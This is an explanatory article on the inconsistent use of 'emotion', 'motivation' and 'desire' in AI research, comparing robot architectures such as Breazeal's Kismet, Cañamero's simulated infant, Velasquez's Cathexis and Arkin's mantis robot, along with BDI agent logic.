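# Emotion, motivation and desire as terms in AI research: inconsistent use and the confusion of human with artificial senses

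## What do "emotion", "motivation" and "desire" mean, and what is the complaint about their use in AI?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long borrowed words for mental states from psychology and everyday speech. They may say that a robot has "drives", a planning program has "desires" or a chatbot has "emotions". The mechanisms these words name can have very little in common. "Emotion", for example, can mean a number that rises and falls inside a robot's controller or a pattern in the internal activity of a neural network. Matthias Scheutz, then a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, objected to the practice in *Agents with or without Emotions?* (2002), a short conference paper about programs and robots that their makers described as emotional. One passage in the paper, only a few sentences long, combines three claims that need separate treatment.

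Some researchers treat emotions as a special kind of motivation, while others distinguish clearly between the two. For the first view, Scheutz cites the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, who gave her robot a "motivational system" in *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using “emotions”, “drives” and facial expressions* (1998). For the second, he cites a 1997 paper by Cañamero. He argues that a research community whose members use the words so differently can easily lose track of what anyone is talking about, and may end up with a terminology in which claims are "nearly meaningless". Researchers often point out that they do not mean human emotions, motivations or desires, but Scheutz thinks this helps little if they later take it for granted that the human words apply to their machines anyway.

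Anyone can check the point about classification by reading the two papers. The point about lost readers is partly a prediction, and Scheutz gives no example of a reader misled by the mixed vocabulary. He names nobody in the passage about disclaimers, but Breazeal's title puts "emotions" and "drives" in quotation marks, and he elsewhere quotes her paper as stating, without quotation marks around "emotion", that the robot "has several emotion processes".

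In *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004), Aaron Sloman, an AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, showed how the word "emotion" can lose its meaning. He examined the popular claim that intelligence requires emotions. If "emotion" covers every goal and preference, the claim is trivially true, since nothing acts without a motive or chooses without a preference. If the word covers only states in which one part of a system disrupts another, as when we call somebody "emotional", Sloman holds that the claim is false, because such states often get in the way of sensible decisions. Two people can therefore agree that intelligence requires emotions but mean different things.

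In 1981 Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher argued that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world would need mechanisms that make emotional interruptions possible. Sloman reports that many readers thought they had said emotions are required for intelligence. Part of this misreading is a logical error, because it mistakes a side effect for a requirement. Sloman is also not a neutral judge of how people read his own work, but his report is some evidence that readers do get confused.

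### The words, and a shop that is shut

In this literature, an *agent* is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it. Its *architecture* is its components and the ways they interact. Sloman describes an architecture by listing its components, their connections, the forms in which they hold information, and what each component is for. A *language model* is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write and converse.

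An example shows how the psychological terms relate. Suppose a woman who has not eaten since breakfast walks to the corner shop and finds it shut. Her energy level has dropped below the range her body maintains, which pushes her to act. An internal variable that works this way is a *drive*. The hunger she notices is a *feeling*, the conscious experience of a bodily state or of an emotion. Her wish for a sandwich is a *desire*. *Motivation* is whatever sets, ranks or energises her goals, and here it put lunch ahead of the letter she was writing and got her out of her chair. When she sees that the shop is shut, she judges that it ought to be open at this hour and that the closure is keeping her from lunch. This evaluation is *appraisal*, which many theories take to cause emotion. The *emotion* is the brief, unpleasant flash of anger that follows, directed at something that matters to her. An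 hour later she is still short with everyone and could not say why. That is a *mood*, which is longer and more diffuse and has no clear object. *Affect* is the wider class that includes the anger, the mood and the unpleasantness of being hungry.

Almost every classification in this story is disputed, including that of hunger. Scheutz notes that some writers count hunger and curiosity as emotions while others do not. The 2026 entry on emotion in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists hunger, tiredness and pain as edge cases. Those who exclude hunger usually argue that emotions respond to events outside the body, whether real, remembered or imagined, whereas hunger starts inside it. Others reply that the smell of good food also makes people hungry. The roboticist Ronald Arkin writes of "motivational drives such as hunger and fear", which classes fear as a motivation, like hunger,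 rather than as an emotion.

The term "desire" is also used inconsistently. In *Jingle-Jangle Fallacies in Motivation Science* (2023), the psychologist Reinhard Pekrun treats desire as the core of motivation. He argues that hunger motivates eating only once it becomes a desire to eat, and that a dieter who reads hunger as a sign of success may become more determined not to eat. But Pekrun's core motivation combines the thought of a desired state or action with a *feeling* of desire, so it is partly affective. Sloman classes desire as a form of affect, alongside emotion, mood, preference and attitude. Older writers mixed desire and emotion even more freely. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Descartes counted desire among his six primary passions, and William James's examples of emotion in 1884 included lust, greed and curiosity.

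The distinction between emotion and feeling matters most for machines. The same encyclopedia entry gives the textbook view that feelings are conscious by definition, while emotions can occur without awareness and show in behaviour or brain activity. Scheutz draws a similar distinction based on an agent's architecture. An agent has emotions if its architecture supports certain processes, such as appraisal, but it has feelings only if it also represents parts of itself and monitors those representations. Other researchers, including the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, want to reserve "emotion" for cases where there is evidence of conscious experience. A roboticist who writes "our robot has emotions, but we claim nothing about experience" is therefore consistent under Scheutz's definition, but under LeDoux's has no grounds for saying the robot has emotions.

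### Psychology has no agreed definition to lend

AI researchers can't settle what "emotion", "motivation" and "desire" mean by looking the words up. In *A Categorized List of Emotion Definitions, with Suggestions for a Consensual Definition*, Kleinginna and Kleinginna (1981) collected 92 definitions of emotion, mostly from textbooks and dictionaries of psychology, and 9 statements by writers who doubted that the concept was useful. They sorted these into eleven categories, placing each definition according to its main emphasis and recording what else it mentioned.

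| Category | What the definitions stress | Main emphasis | Secondary emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective | Feelings of arousal, pleasure or displeasure | 23 | 44 |
| Cognitive | Appraisal and labelling | 4 | 47 |
| External stimuli | Triggers outside the person | 3 | 24 |
| Physiological | Bodily mechanisms | 7 | 59 |
| Expressive behaviour | Responses that others can observe | 2 | 43 |
| Disruptive | Disorganising effects | 3 | 5 |
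| Adaptive | Usefulness in meeting needs | 2 | 14 |
| Multiaspect | Several components at once | 32 | 1 |
| Restrictive | Difference from other processes | 9 | 10 |
| Motivational | Overlap with motivation | 7 | 31 |
| Sceptical | Doubts about the concept | 9 | 0 |

The restrictive and motivational rows bear directly on Scheutz's complaint. Nine definitions mainly distinguish emotion from something else, most often from other affective states or from motivation. Seven mainly stress that emotion and motivation overlap, and 31 more mention the motivational side. Most writers who stress the overlap hold that emotions energise motives, without calling the two identical. Silvan Tomkins and Carroll Izard went further and counted emotions as our primary motives. A robot builder in the 1990s could therefore have found psychologists to support either scheme, and at least part of the disagreement Scheutz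 noticed in AI was inherited from psychology.

The numbers give only a rough idea of how much definitions vary. Kleinginna and Kleinginna say they chose the categories and sorted the definitions unsystematically, in discussion with colleagues, and specialists don't put their careful definitions in introductory textbooks. In their own definition, they try to include nearly everything, describing emotion as a complex set of interactions that can give rise to feelings, thoughts, bodily changes and behaviour. But they also require that neural and hormonal systems mediate those interactions. Read literally, this requirement excludes every computer, so an AI researcher who adopted the definition would have to ignore part of it to apply it to a machine.

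Definitions of motivation also vary widely. The same pair published a companion survey that year, which sorted 102 statements defining or criticising the term into nine categories of definition and a tenth for sceptical statements. Some definitions stress what energises behaviour, others stress what directs it, and they range from narrow to nearly all-inclusive. Four decades later, Pekrun still finds people using "motivation" in many ways, though he thinks they all refer to mental processes that shape the goal direction, intensity and persistence of behaviour. No one has found a common meaning this clear for emotion. Pekrun's definition is broad enough to include fear, but it excludes purely physiological variables because it covers only mental processes. Under this definition, the woman's low energy level can influence her motivation but is not part of it.

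The situation for emotion has not changed much since 1981. *Emotion* (2018), the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports no agreed definition in either philosophy or the sciences of affect. It describes three long-running traditions, which define emotions as feelings, as evaluations, or as motivational states. According to the 2026 encyclopedia entry, researchers still dispute what belongs in the category, and some propose abandoning it. *Emotion*, a chapter by Niedenthal, Neta and Wood (2025) in a handbook of social psychology, opens by calling emotions the fuel that motivates behaviour.

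### Emotion as a cluster concept

Scheutz argues that definitions of emotion never converge because emotion is a *cluster concept*. We can list what is typical of emotions, but no set of conditions picks out all of them and nothing else. A classical concept, by contrast, has conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. A triangle, for example, is a closed plane figure with three straight sides.

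The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the typical features of emotion with a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. She judges the bear dangerous, her heart races, she has an unpleasant feeling, her eyes widen and her jaw drops, she is inclined to flee, and her attention narrows. Prototypical episodes have all of these features, but theorists have trouble saying which are essential because some familiar emotions lack one or more of them. Regret has no standard facial expression, sadness, unlike rage, may involve no strong push to act, and fear of failing in life can be unconscious.

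Scheutz adds in a footnote that a cluster concept can have perfectly clear cases, and need not be vague or, like baldness, a matter of degree.

He regards the diversity of definitions as strong evidence that emotion is a concept of this kind. That seems hasty, because experts might also disagree if they are studying several different things under one name, and some philosophers and psychologists have more or less concluded this about the everyday category. Experiments on how people ordinarily use the word support his view better. They show that people consider fear a better example of an emotion than awe, and disagree about whether boredom is one. But those experiments are about the word, and scientists might still find a more orderly category behind it.

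A robot might register an obstacle as dangerous, back away and widen its mechanical eyes. It would then have three of the hiker's features, but no heartbeat and, so far as anyone can tell, no experience. One researcher could call its state fear and another could refuse to, and neither would be misusing the word, because no rule fixes how many features are enough. They can still understand each other if each says which features the robot has and why those features justify the label. Scheutz complains that authors seldom do this. He presents the omission as an old habit in AI, citing Drew McDermott's earlier criticism of how the field labels its programs.

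### Drift over time, or inconsistency at one time

Scheutz's two citations show inconsistency between authors writing at the same time. Cañamero's paper dates from 1997 and Breazeal's from 1998, and they disagree. Scheutz writes of "subtle changes in terminology", which sounds like *terminological drift*, an unannounced change in what a term means over time. But nothing in this disagreement suggests that either author changed her usage, or that the field moved from one scheme to the other.

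For comparison, the meaning of "self-efficacy" did drift in psychology. According to Pekrun, when Albert Bandura introduced the term in 1977, it meant a person's expectation of being able to perform a particular action at a particular moment, such as solving the equation in front of them. By the 1990s, Bandura and others also used it for a general belief in one's abilities across tasks and over time. Pekrun says it is no longer clear what an author means by the word unless they specify. "Emotion" itself may also have shifted, though more loosely. Robert Plutchik compared 28 definitions in 1980 and saw no movement in any direction. Kleinginna and Kleinginna, with a larger sample, found that 47% of their sources from before 1970 mentioned the affective side of emotion, against 78% of those from 1970 onwards. The later group contained far more introductory textbooks, which might have skewed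 the comparison, though they report the same trend within each of their three main types of source. Even so, this is a change in what different authors chose to stress, and does not show that anyone changed what they meant by the word without saying so.

When authors use a term inconsistently, a reader need only look up each one's definition and hold them to it. That fails if the term has drifted, because the definition an author gave ten years ago may no longer fit how the same author uses the term now. Showing drift in AI would require following one word through a series of dated papers, preferably from one research group, and comparing the stated definitions with the use, which Scheutz did not attempt.

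Inconsistent use comes in two kinds, which Pekrun calls by names from the 1920s. In a *jingle* fallacy, people use one word for different things. In a *jangle* fallacy, they use different words for the same thing. His example of the second is a student's dread of an exam, which a motivation researcher may call a motivation and an emotion researcher will insist is an emotion. Scheutz does not say which fallacy applies to Breazeal and Cañamero. They may have built different mechanisms and called them both emotions, or built much the same mechanism and given it different names. We could find out only by examining the mechanisms inside the robots.

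## How did robot builders classify emotions and motivations?

Breazeal and Cañamero both set out to build artificial infants. Breazeal, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted people to care for her robot as they would a baby, so that it could learn from them. Cañamero's *Modeling Motivations and Emotions as a Basis for Intelligent Behavior* (1997) describes a simulated newborn in a two-dimensional world, the first stage of an experiment modelled on an infant's cognitive development. Both designs have needs that build up until something satisfies them, as well as states that their designers call emotions. The two designs are closer on needs than Scheutz's contrast suggests, but further apart on emotions.

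### Breazeal's drives and emotions

The robot was a head with two cameras, movable eyes, eyebrows and ears. In *The Evolution of Simple Affective States in Multi-Agent Environments* (2001), Scheutz calls the design Kismet, the name by which the robot became well known.

Breazeal built every drive, emotion, behaviour and facial movement from the same kind of unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together, and adds a constant:

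x = (w₁i₁ + w₂i₂ + … + wₙiₙ) + b

Here x is the unit's activation, the i's are its inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant, or bias. An input with a positive weight excites the unit, and one with a negative weight inhibits it. Once x exceeds a threshold, the unit becomes active and can pass some of its activation to other units or produce a movement. The equation is the same for emotions and drives, which differ in what they connect to, what values they can take, and how they change over time.

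A drive runs from a large negative number to a large positive one, with a comfortable range in the middle. High positive values mean that the robot is getting too little stimulation, and high negative values that it is getting too much. If nothing satisfies the drive, it intensifies as time passes. The robot had four:

| Drive | Too little stimulation | Too much stimulation | What satisfies it |
|---|---|---|---|
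| Social | Lonely | Asocial | Playing with people |
| Stimulation | Bored | Confused | Playing with toys |
| Security | Secure | Insecure | Having its expectations violated |
| Fatigue | Exhausted | None given | Sleep |

Left alone, the security drive drifts towards "secure", which here means that the robot's predictions keep coming true. The robot then needs a surprise to bring the drive back, although the name suggests the opposite, a drive that pushes the robot towards safety.

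The further a drive moves from its comfortable range, the more activation it passes to the behaviour that satisfies it. For three of the four drives, that behaviour also needs something from the environment. For example, the robot cannot play with people when nobody is there. If circumstances block the satisfying behaviour, the robot may be able to start an *appetitive* behaviour, a strategy for making the satisfying behaviour possible.

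The eight emotions were anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise, interest and excitement. An emotion's activation starts at zero and cannot go below it. Once the activation has passed its threshold, it fades back towards a baseline unless something sustains it, whereas a drive left alone grows. Emotions receive input from drives, other emotions and pain, which in this robot means a light or sound too strong for the sensors. A drive feeds positive emotions such as happiness or interest when it is within its comfortable range, and anger, disgust or sadness when it is outside that range. Conflicting emotions, such as happiness and anger, inhibit each other.

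Breazeal uses the emotions to control the robot's facial expression and to regulate its exchanges with the carer. A person who sees an angry face, for example, may change what they are doing. In the early experiments, this loop was only partly in place. A person played with the robot by moving sliders on a screen, which stood in for the visual input that cameras would later supply.

Scheutz states that Breazeal treats emotions as a kind of motivation. Breazeal's definition supports this, since she writes that motivations "encompass drives, emotions, and pain". She also puts drives and emotions together in what she calls the motivational system, but this is weaker evidence because the system also includes facial expressions, which are not motivations.

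### Cañamero's motivations and emotions

In her abstract, Cañamero defines motivations as impulses to action based on bodily needs, and emotions as "peripheral and cognitive responses triggered by the recognition of a significant event", where "peripheral" means bodily. She models both with physiological parameters, which are numbers that describe the state of the creature's simulated body, and compares both to control systems. A thermostat, for example, is a control system that measures the temperature and switches on the heating when it falls too far below a target. Hunger can work the same way if the system measures energy and corrects a shortage by eating.

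In the scheme Cañamero's abstract describes, a motivation becomes aroused, guides how the creature chooses and organises its behaviour, and subsides when the creature has satisfied the need. Emotions then "exert further control" by releasing simulated hormones. These signals can, among other effects, enable the selected behaviour or change its intensity.

Some later systems used a fuller set of bodily parameters. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey, describes a 2005 design by Coutinho and colleagues in which eating raises the agent's blood sugar, drinking raises its vascular volume, bed rest raises its energy, play raises its endorphin level, and hitting an obstacle lowers its bodily integrity.

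In *Designing Emotions for Activity Selection* (2000), Cañamero proposes viewing emotions as mechanisms that change or maintain an agent's relation to its environment, rather than change the environment itself. In *Hormonal Modulation of Perception in Motivation-Based Action Selection Architectures* (2005), Avila-García and Cañamero describe artificial hormones as a second-order mechanism that adjusts how motivations and outside stimuli determine which behaviour the robot carries out.

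### Low energy and a blocked path

We can compare the two designs by imagining an agent whose energy is falling, with food nearby and an obstacle in the way. Breazeal's robot did not eat, and she mentions hunger only as an example from animals, so we have to give her robot a hunger drive that follows the same rules as its other drives.

In Breazeal's design, the hunger drive changes first, rising over time until it leaves its comfortable range. It then passes activation to the eating behaviour, but eating also requires food within reach, so that behaviour stays below its threshold. An appetitive behaviour, such as going round the obstacle, may start instead. Meanwhile, the drive also passes activation to the anger unit.

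In an invented example, if the hunger drive is 6 with a weight of 2, happiness is 2 with a weight of −1, and the bias is 1, then anger has an activation of 12 − 2 + 1 = 11. With a threshold of 8, the robot shows an angry face. A carer sees it and moves the obstacle, and the robot eats. Once the hunger drive has fallen to 1 and happiness has risen to 3, anger's activation is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, which is below the threshold.

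If no carer comes, the robot shows increasing distress, up to extreme anger, and finally puts itself to sleep. Sleep returns all the drives to their comfortable ranges. Breazeal compares this to infants, who may fall into a disturbed sleep when they are very upset. Sleeping makes some sense as a response to loneliness or overstimulation. But it would reset a hunger drive while the battery stayed empty, because the drive is a number that rises with time and does not measure the robot's energy.

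In Cañamero's scheme, a physiological parameter, energy, drops first. The shortage arouses hunger, which she would call a motivation, and hunger selects a behaviour such as heading for food. An emotion arises only if the creature recognises an obstacle as a significant event. Anger is the obvious candidate, although her abstract does not match particular emotions to particular events. The emotion would release a hormone, which might make the creature pursue its current behaviour more vigorously. If the creature gets past the obstacle and eats, its energy recovers and the motivation subsides.

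Both designs could therefore produce something called anger, but for different reasons. In Breazeal's design, anger comes from a drive that stays too high, and the obstacle matters only because it keeps the drive there. A robot left waiting with no food in the room would get just as angry. In Cañamero's, anger depends on recognising an event, so a creature whose energy merely ran down would be hungry without any emotion. Anger also changes the creature's own behaviour, whereas Breazeal's robot shows it on its face and relies on a human to help.

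The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* describes a robot controller that Gadanho and Hallam developed between 1998 and 2001. The robot's hunger rises with every time step without resources, and its restlessness rises when it makes no progress. Low energy produces sadness and high restlessness produces anger, so a hungry robot stuck behind an obstacle could be both sad and angry. The survey calls all the controller's internal variables drives, including temperature, which rises when the motors work hard. Cañamero would more naturally call temperature a physiological parameter.

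### Is Breazeal's "drive" Cañamero's "motivation"?

The difference between "drive" and "motivation" is largely one of wording. Both words refer to something that grows with an unmet need, favours behaviour that would meet the need, and subsides afterwards. Replacing "drive" with "motivation" throughout Breazeal's account of the mechanism would not change how the robot works. Only her definition would have to change, because she already uses "motivation" for drives, emotions and pain together.

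Part of the disagreement Scheutz noticed is thus about how much the word "motivation" covers. Breazeal clearly separates drives from emotions because drives are cyclical and have a comfortable range, whereas emotions flare up and fade. Cañamero separates them in roughly the same way. But Breazeal uses "motivation" for both, and Cañamero uses it for only one. In Pekrun's terms, this combines a jangle (two names for much the same thing) with a jingle (one name for different things).

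Breazeal's drives only partly match Cañamero's motivations. Cañamero ties motivations to bodily needs, but three of Breazeal's drives concern company, stimulation and correct predictions, which the robot's body does not need. Breazeal's social and stimulation drives can also move too far in either direction. If a person moves about too much or comes too close to the camera, the social drive enters its asocial range, and the robot then favours behaviour that ends the contact. Cañamero's abstract does not mention a second direction. She also uses separate terms for the bodily quantity and the impulse it produces, while Breazeal represents both with a single number.

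The larger difference is in how the two papers use "emotion", a word they share. The emotions in the two papers have different triggers and act through different channels, as the blocked path shows. Swapping the names of the needs would not change this. A reader who followed Scheutz's contrast would look for the problem in the word "motivation" and might assume that "emotion" meant the same in both papers.

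### Cathexis, where an emotion inherits from a motivation

Breazeal writes that her emotion system most closely resembles one by Juan Velasquez, who had completed a master's thesis at MIT two years earlier. In *Cathexis*, Velasquez (1996) presents a computational model of emotions and applies it to a simulated toddler named Simon. He counts drives, emotions and pain as motivations, as Breazeal later did, and says he is following Tomkins and Izard. So at least Breazeal's side of the disagreement in AI can be traced through Velasquez to psychology.

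Cathexis models six basic emotions: anger, fear, sadness, happiness, disgust and surprise. Each has its own unit, and the unit's intensity at each time step follows a rule that, in simplified notation, reads:

new intensity = Ψ(old intensity) + elicitors + excitation − inhibition

The function Ψ makes the previous intensity decay. Elicitors trigger the emotion, and Velasquez allows four kinds: neural processes, bodily expression such as a clenched fist, other motivations, and cognition, which includes appraisal. Excitation and inhibition come from the other emotions. The model keeps the resulting intensity between zero and a maximum set for each emotion. An emotion affects behaviour and other emotions only when its intensity exceeds its activation threshold, which is lower than the maximum.

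A drive in Cathexis has a growth rate and a damping rate, and the agent's behaviour feeds back into it. In the low-energy example, hunger would grow until the toddler ate, and because hunger counts as a motivation, it could also elicit sadness or anger. The active emotions would then help decide which "emotional behaviour" wins control. These behaviours compete on the strength of the motivations and external stimuli that favour them, and the winner can change the agent's face, posture and drives. Emotions in Cathexis therefore directly influence which behaviour the agent chooses, as well as controlling the expression that others read.

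The Cathexis code makes the classification unusually explicit. Velasquez wrote a general class called *Motivation*, a template for software objects, and derived two more specific classes from it, one for drives and one for emotions. A derived class is a special kind of the class above it, so emotions in Cathexis are a kind of motivation, which clearly illustrates Scheutz's point. But the two classes inherit little more than a name, an intensity and a few operations such as updating that intensity, and each adds its own rules for how the intensity changes. A programmer might have set up the same inheritance only to avoid writing the shared parts twice, although Velasquez also gives theoretical reasons for it.

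In the body of his thesis, Velasquez includes emotions among the motivations, in both the theory and the code. A conference paper he published in 1997 does the same in its title, "Modeling emotions and other motivations in synthetic agents", as given in the reference list of *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023). The thesis abstract seems to separate the two when it describes the influence of emotions "on the motivations and behavior of the agents". This fits his usage elsewhere if "the motivations" means the agent's other motivations, which emotions in Cathexis can affect. The abstract's wording is therefore at worst careless, not a sign that his terminology changed within a single year.

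The two MIT projects defined "mood" differently. For Velasquez, a mood is a low level of arousal in an emotion unit, below the threshold at which the emotion becomes active. For Breazeal, moods occur when events keep an emotion's activation slightly above the threshold. A robot with mild, lasting anger just below the threshold would be in a mood by Velasquez's definition but not by Breazeal's. They also represent temperament differently, Velasquez by the height of the threshold and Breazeal by the bias. Each explains how the word applies to their own model, so a careful reader can work out the difference, but the models are similar enough that it would be easy to overlook.

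### Arkin's hungry and frightened mantis

Arkin, who worked at the Georgia Institute of Technology, came to the subject through ethology, the study of animal behaviour in natural settings. In *Moving Up the Food Chain*, he says that most ethologists speak of "motivation" where others say "emotion", and that he prefers "motivation" because he finds "emotion" vague. When he has to distinguish the two, he treats emotions as the subset of motivations that support an agent's survival. He says emotions adjust behaviour already under way, while motivations can also lead to new goal-seeking behaviour, such as a strategy for getting food.

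One of his examples is a six-legged robot modelled on the praying mantis, which he built with colleagues in Atlanta and Mexico City. The robot responds to coloured objects. Green ones stand for predators and purple ones for mates, while orange ones are prey, unless they are at least twice as tall as they are wide, in which case they are hiding places. Three variables, all starting at zero, influence which behaviour prevails:

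- Hunger rises steadily with time and returns to zero when the robot reaches prey.
- Sex-drive rises at half that rate and returns to zero when the robot reaches a mate.
- Fear stays at zero until a predator comes into view, jumps to a fixed high value, and returns to zero when the predator is gone.

In one run, the robot stood still while a predator was in view. After someone removed the predator, the robot went to the prey. Once it had "eaten", it ignored food and moved towards the mate.

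Arkin calls all three variables motivational, but they follow different rules. Hunger and sex-drive build up over time, whereas fear responds to an event. By Cañamero's definitions, hunger and sex-drive resemble motivations and fear resembles an emotion. By Breazeal's, hunger and sex-drive resemble drives, but fear would fade gradually, whereas Arkin's switches off at once. Arkin's own definition allows fear to be both a motivation and an emotion, so listing it with hunger as a motivational drive, as the abstract does, does not rule out its being an emotion. He reluctantly concedes that some of the variables "might be construed as emotions".

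In the low-energy example, Arkin's robot is drawn more strongly to any prey in view as its hunger rises, but none of its three variables responds to an obstacle in the way. It gets hungrier at the usual rate and never becomes frustrated, because Arkin gave it no variable for frustration. Its hunger also doesn't measure its energy. Arkin contrasts this robot with Grey Walter's "turtle", a much earlier robot that avoided light unless it needed recharging. As he describes it, the turtle had no separate variable for hunger, and its motivation was just this exception to the rule for avoiding light.

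The table translates the four vocabularies according to what each part of the machine does.

| Part of the mechanism | Breazeal | Cañamero | Velasquez | Arkin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number that tracks a need | Drive | Physiological parameter | Drive | Motivational variable, such as hunger |
| Push towards meeting the need | Drive | Motivation | Drive | Motivation or drive |
| State with its own trigger | Emotion, set off by drives, pain or other emotions | Emotion, set off by recognising an event | Emotion, set off by any of four kinds of elicitor | Fear, a motivation and arguably an emotion |
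| How that state takes effect | Facial expression, seen by a carer | Simulated hormones | Competition between behaviours | Strength of a behaviour |
| Term for needs and emotions together | Motivation | None in the 1997 abstract | Motivation | Motivation |

The first two rows are easy to translate. The third and fourth are harder because the mechanism changes across each row while the word "emotion" stays almost the same.

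### How fair was Scheutz?

Scheutz classified both papers correctly, since Breazeal counts emotions as motivations and Cañamero defines the two separately. But in her later preface to the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Agents that Want and Like* (2005), Cañamero calls motivation and emotion "highly intertwined" and says they are not always easy to separate. As a first approximation, she links motivation to setting goals and starting action, and emotion to evaluating the agent's relation to its environment. She groups both under "affect". This account of motivation is wider than her 1997 definition, which mentioned only bodily needs, but she was introducing a symposium for psychologists, biologists and philosophers as well as engineers, and the earlier definition had to fit only a simulated newborn.

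Scheutz leaves out how much the contrasted designs have in common, though he knew some of it. He had already drawn the same contrast in his 2001 paper, where he also wrote that Cathexis and Kismet use update rules very similar to those of his own simulated agents. That paper calls hunger and thirst "motivational states" and treats "drives" as another name for them. By his own usage, then, Breazeal's drives were motivations in Cañamero's narrow sense, and he could have told his readers so. He classed fear and anger separately as emotional states, and called all four affective states. The units behind these states worked alike, but those for hunger and thirst depended on sensors for energy and water, while the others responded to an alarm that went off when the agent was about to collide with something.

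Scheutz's charge that researchers could lose track of one another's meaning is plausible for those who read only titles and abstracts, where the scope of "motivation" is unclear. It is less convincing for those who read the full papers, because Breazeal, Velasquez and Arkin all say what they include under the word, so the inconsistency mostly wastes readers' time. Readers are more likely to miss the differences in how researchers use "emotion", which Scheutz's example does not show.

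Scheutz is harder on Breazeal than her paper warrants. He quotes her sentence that the robot "has several emotion processes" as typical of researchers who claim a mental state without explaining it. In the next sentence, Breazeal says that these processes are quite different from human emotions and are meant as rough analogues, especially in the facial expressions that go with them. Scheutz also quotes her remark that various theories of human emotion "strongly inspired" the system, and objects that this doesn't show how closely she followed them, but his quotation stops just before she names Cathexis as the closest model.

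Scheutz lists five things an author should explain about a state: what kind it is, why it deserves its label, how it differs from other states with that label, how the author implemented it, and why the implementation really produces that kind of state. Breazeal explains the kind of state and its implementation in some detail, with an equation, a list of inputs and an account of how an emotion rises and fades, although she does not give the weights. She says that the robot's emotions differ from human ones, but not how. She bases the label on the resemblance to infants' expressions and their effect on carers, which could justify saying that the robot displays anger, but she would need a further argument to justify saying that it has an emotion, so Scheutz's criticism holds on this point.

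## What do "desire", "drive" and "motivation" mean elsewhere in AI?

The robot builders of the 1990s tied most of these words to needs that rose and fell inside a machine. Elsewhere in AI, researchers use them for a set of possible futures, a term in an equation, a prediction about how goal-seeking machines will act, or a kind of diagram. So whether "the robot wants to recharge" is true depends on which definition the speaker is using.

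### Desire as a set of possible worlds

*Belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents are programs designed to represent separately what the program treats as true (beliefs), what it is supposed to bring about (desires), and what it is committed to carrying out (intentions). The scheme draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) formalized it in logic.

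In this logic, a world is a tree with a single past and many branching futures. At any moment, some worlds are *belief-accessible*, meaning that the agent considers them possible, and some are *goal-accessible*, meaning that it desires to be in them. If G(w, t) is the set of worlds that are goal-accessible from world w at time t, then:

GOAL(φ) is true in w at t if and only if φ is true at t in every world in G(w, t)

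A goal is thus whatever is true in all of an agent's desired worlds. Rao and Georgeff give the example of an agent who believes that having a tooth filled always hurts. She gets the filling in all her desired worlds, but at least one can be painless, even though she doesn't believe such a world is possible. The filling is therefore her goal, but the pain is not, as we would also say of a real patient.

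Some BDI logics get this wrong. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe a rule called realism, from earlier work by Cohen and Levesque, under which an agent desires whatever it believes to be true. The patient would then desire the pain, and anyone who believes it will rain would desire rain.

The 1991 paper treats goals as desires that the agent has chosen. Desires may conflict, but goals must be consistent with one another, and the agent must believe it can achieve them. In the 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff use "desires" for the component that holds a system's objectives and their payoffs, and they call this component the system's "motivational state". Their example is an air-traffic system, then on trial at Sydney airport. Users might ask the system to land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and get the most out of the runway, even if it can't do all three.

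A footnote adds that desires, unlike goals, may be incompatible, but the logic later in the same paper requires desires to be consistent. Instructions to land a plane at 19:00 and to keep it in the air until 19:10 could both be desires according to the footnote, but not according to the logic. The meaning of "desire" therefore changes within a few pages, though this probably misleads few readers because the authors say they are simplifying.

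Like a human desire, a BDI desire is directed at a state of affairs and combines with beliefs to produce action. But it involves no feeling of wanting or bodily need, and it is satisfied only in the sense that its objective is met. In the 1995 logic, desires also don't vary in strength, since the agent either desires a proposition or does not.

### Motivation as the source of goals

The air-traffic system gets its objectives from people. In *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, Luck and d'Inverno (1998) tried to explain how an agent could generate its own. They define a goal as a state of affairs to achieve, and a motivation as something that gives the agent a reason to achieve it. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may produce the goal of robbing a bank, though greed itself does not describe a state of the world.

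Luck and d'Inverno write a motivation as a triple ⟨m, v, b⟩, where m is its kind, v its strength, and b whether the strength is fixed. A variable hunger of strength 7 would be ⟨hunger, 7, False⟩. The agent also has a store of known goals. A function scores each set of goals by how well achieving it would serve the agent's motivations, given the goals the agent already has, and the agent adopts the highest-scoring set. If recharging scores 7, delivering a letter 3 and doing both 8, a robot would adopt both. They leave it to the designer to work out where the numbers come from.

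In this scheme, motivations also make an agent autonomous. A table that holds up someone's computer is an agent because it serves that person's goal, but it is not autonomous. A riveting robot with motivations such as hunger and achievement would be autonomous. The names of the motivations matter very little. One example links curiosity to the goal of avoiding obstacles, which the definitions allow even though it is an odd goal for curiosity to produce.

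Morignot and Hayes-Roth (1995), in *Why does an Agent Act*, applied a similar idea to an office robot. They adapted five motivations from the psychologist Abraham Maslow: physiology, safety, affiliation, achievement and learning. Each has a weight for its general importance and a strength for the current need. The robot chooses its next reasoning step by scoring each available one. It multiplies weight, strength and relevance for each motivation, then adds up the results. If a need passes a threshold and no current goal would meet it, the robot creates a new goal. In one scenario, its battery runs low while it is fetching a book and making copies, so it goes to the nearest socket, recharges, and then finishes the errand.

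The physiological motivation grew as the battery emptied, so it tracked a real shortage, unlike the hunger of Arkin's mantis, which rose with time alone. The safety motivation matched its name much less well. Morignot and Hayes-Roth intended it to rise as danger got closer, but in the version they built it was a constant.

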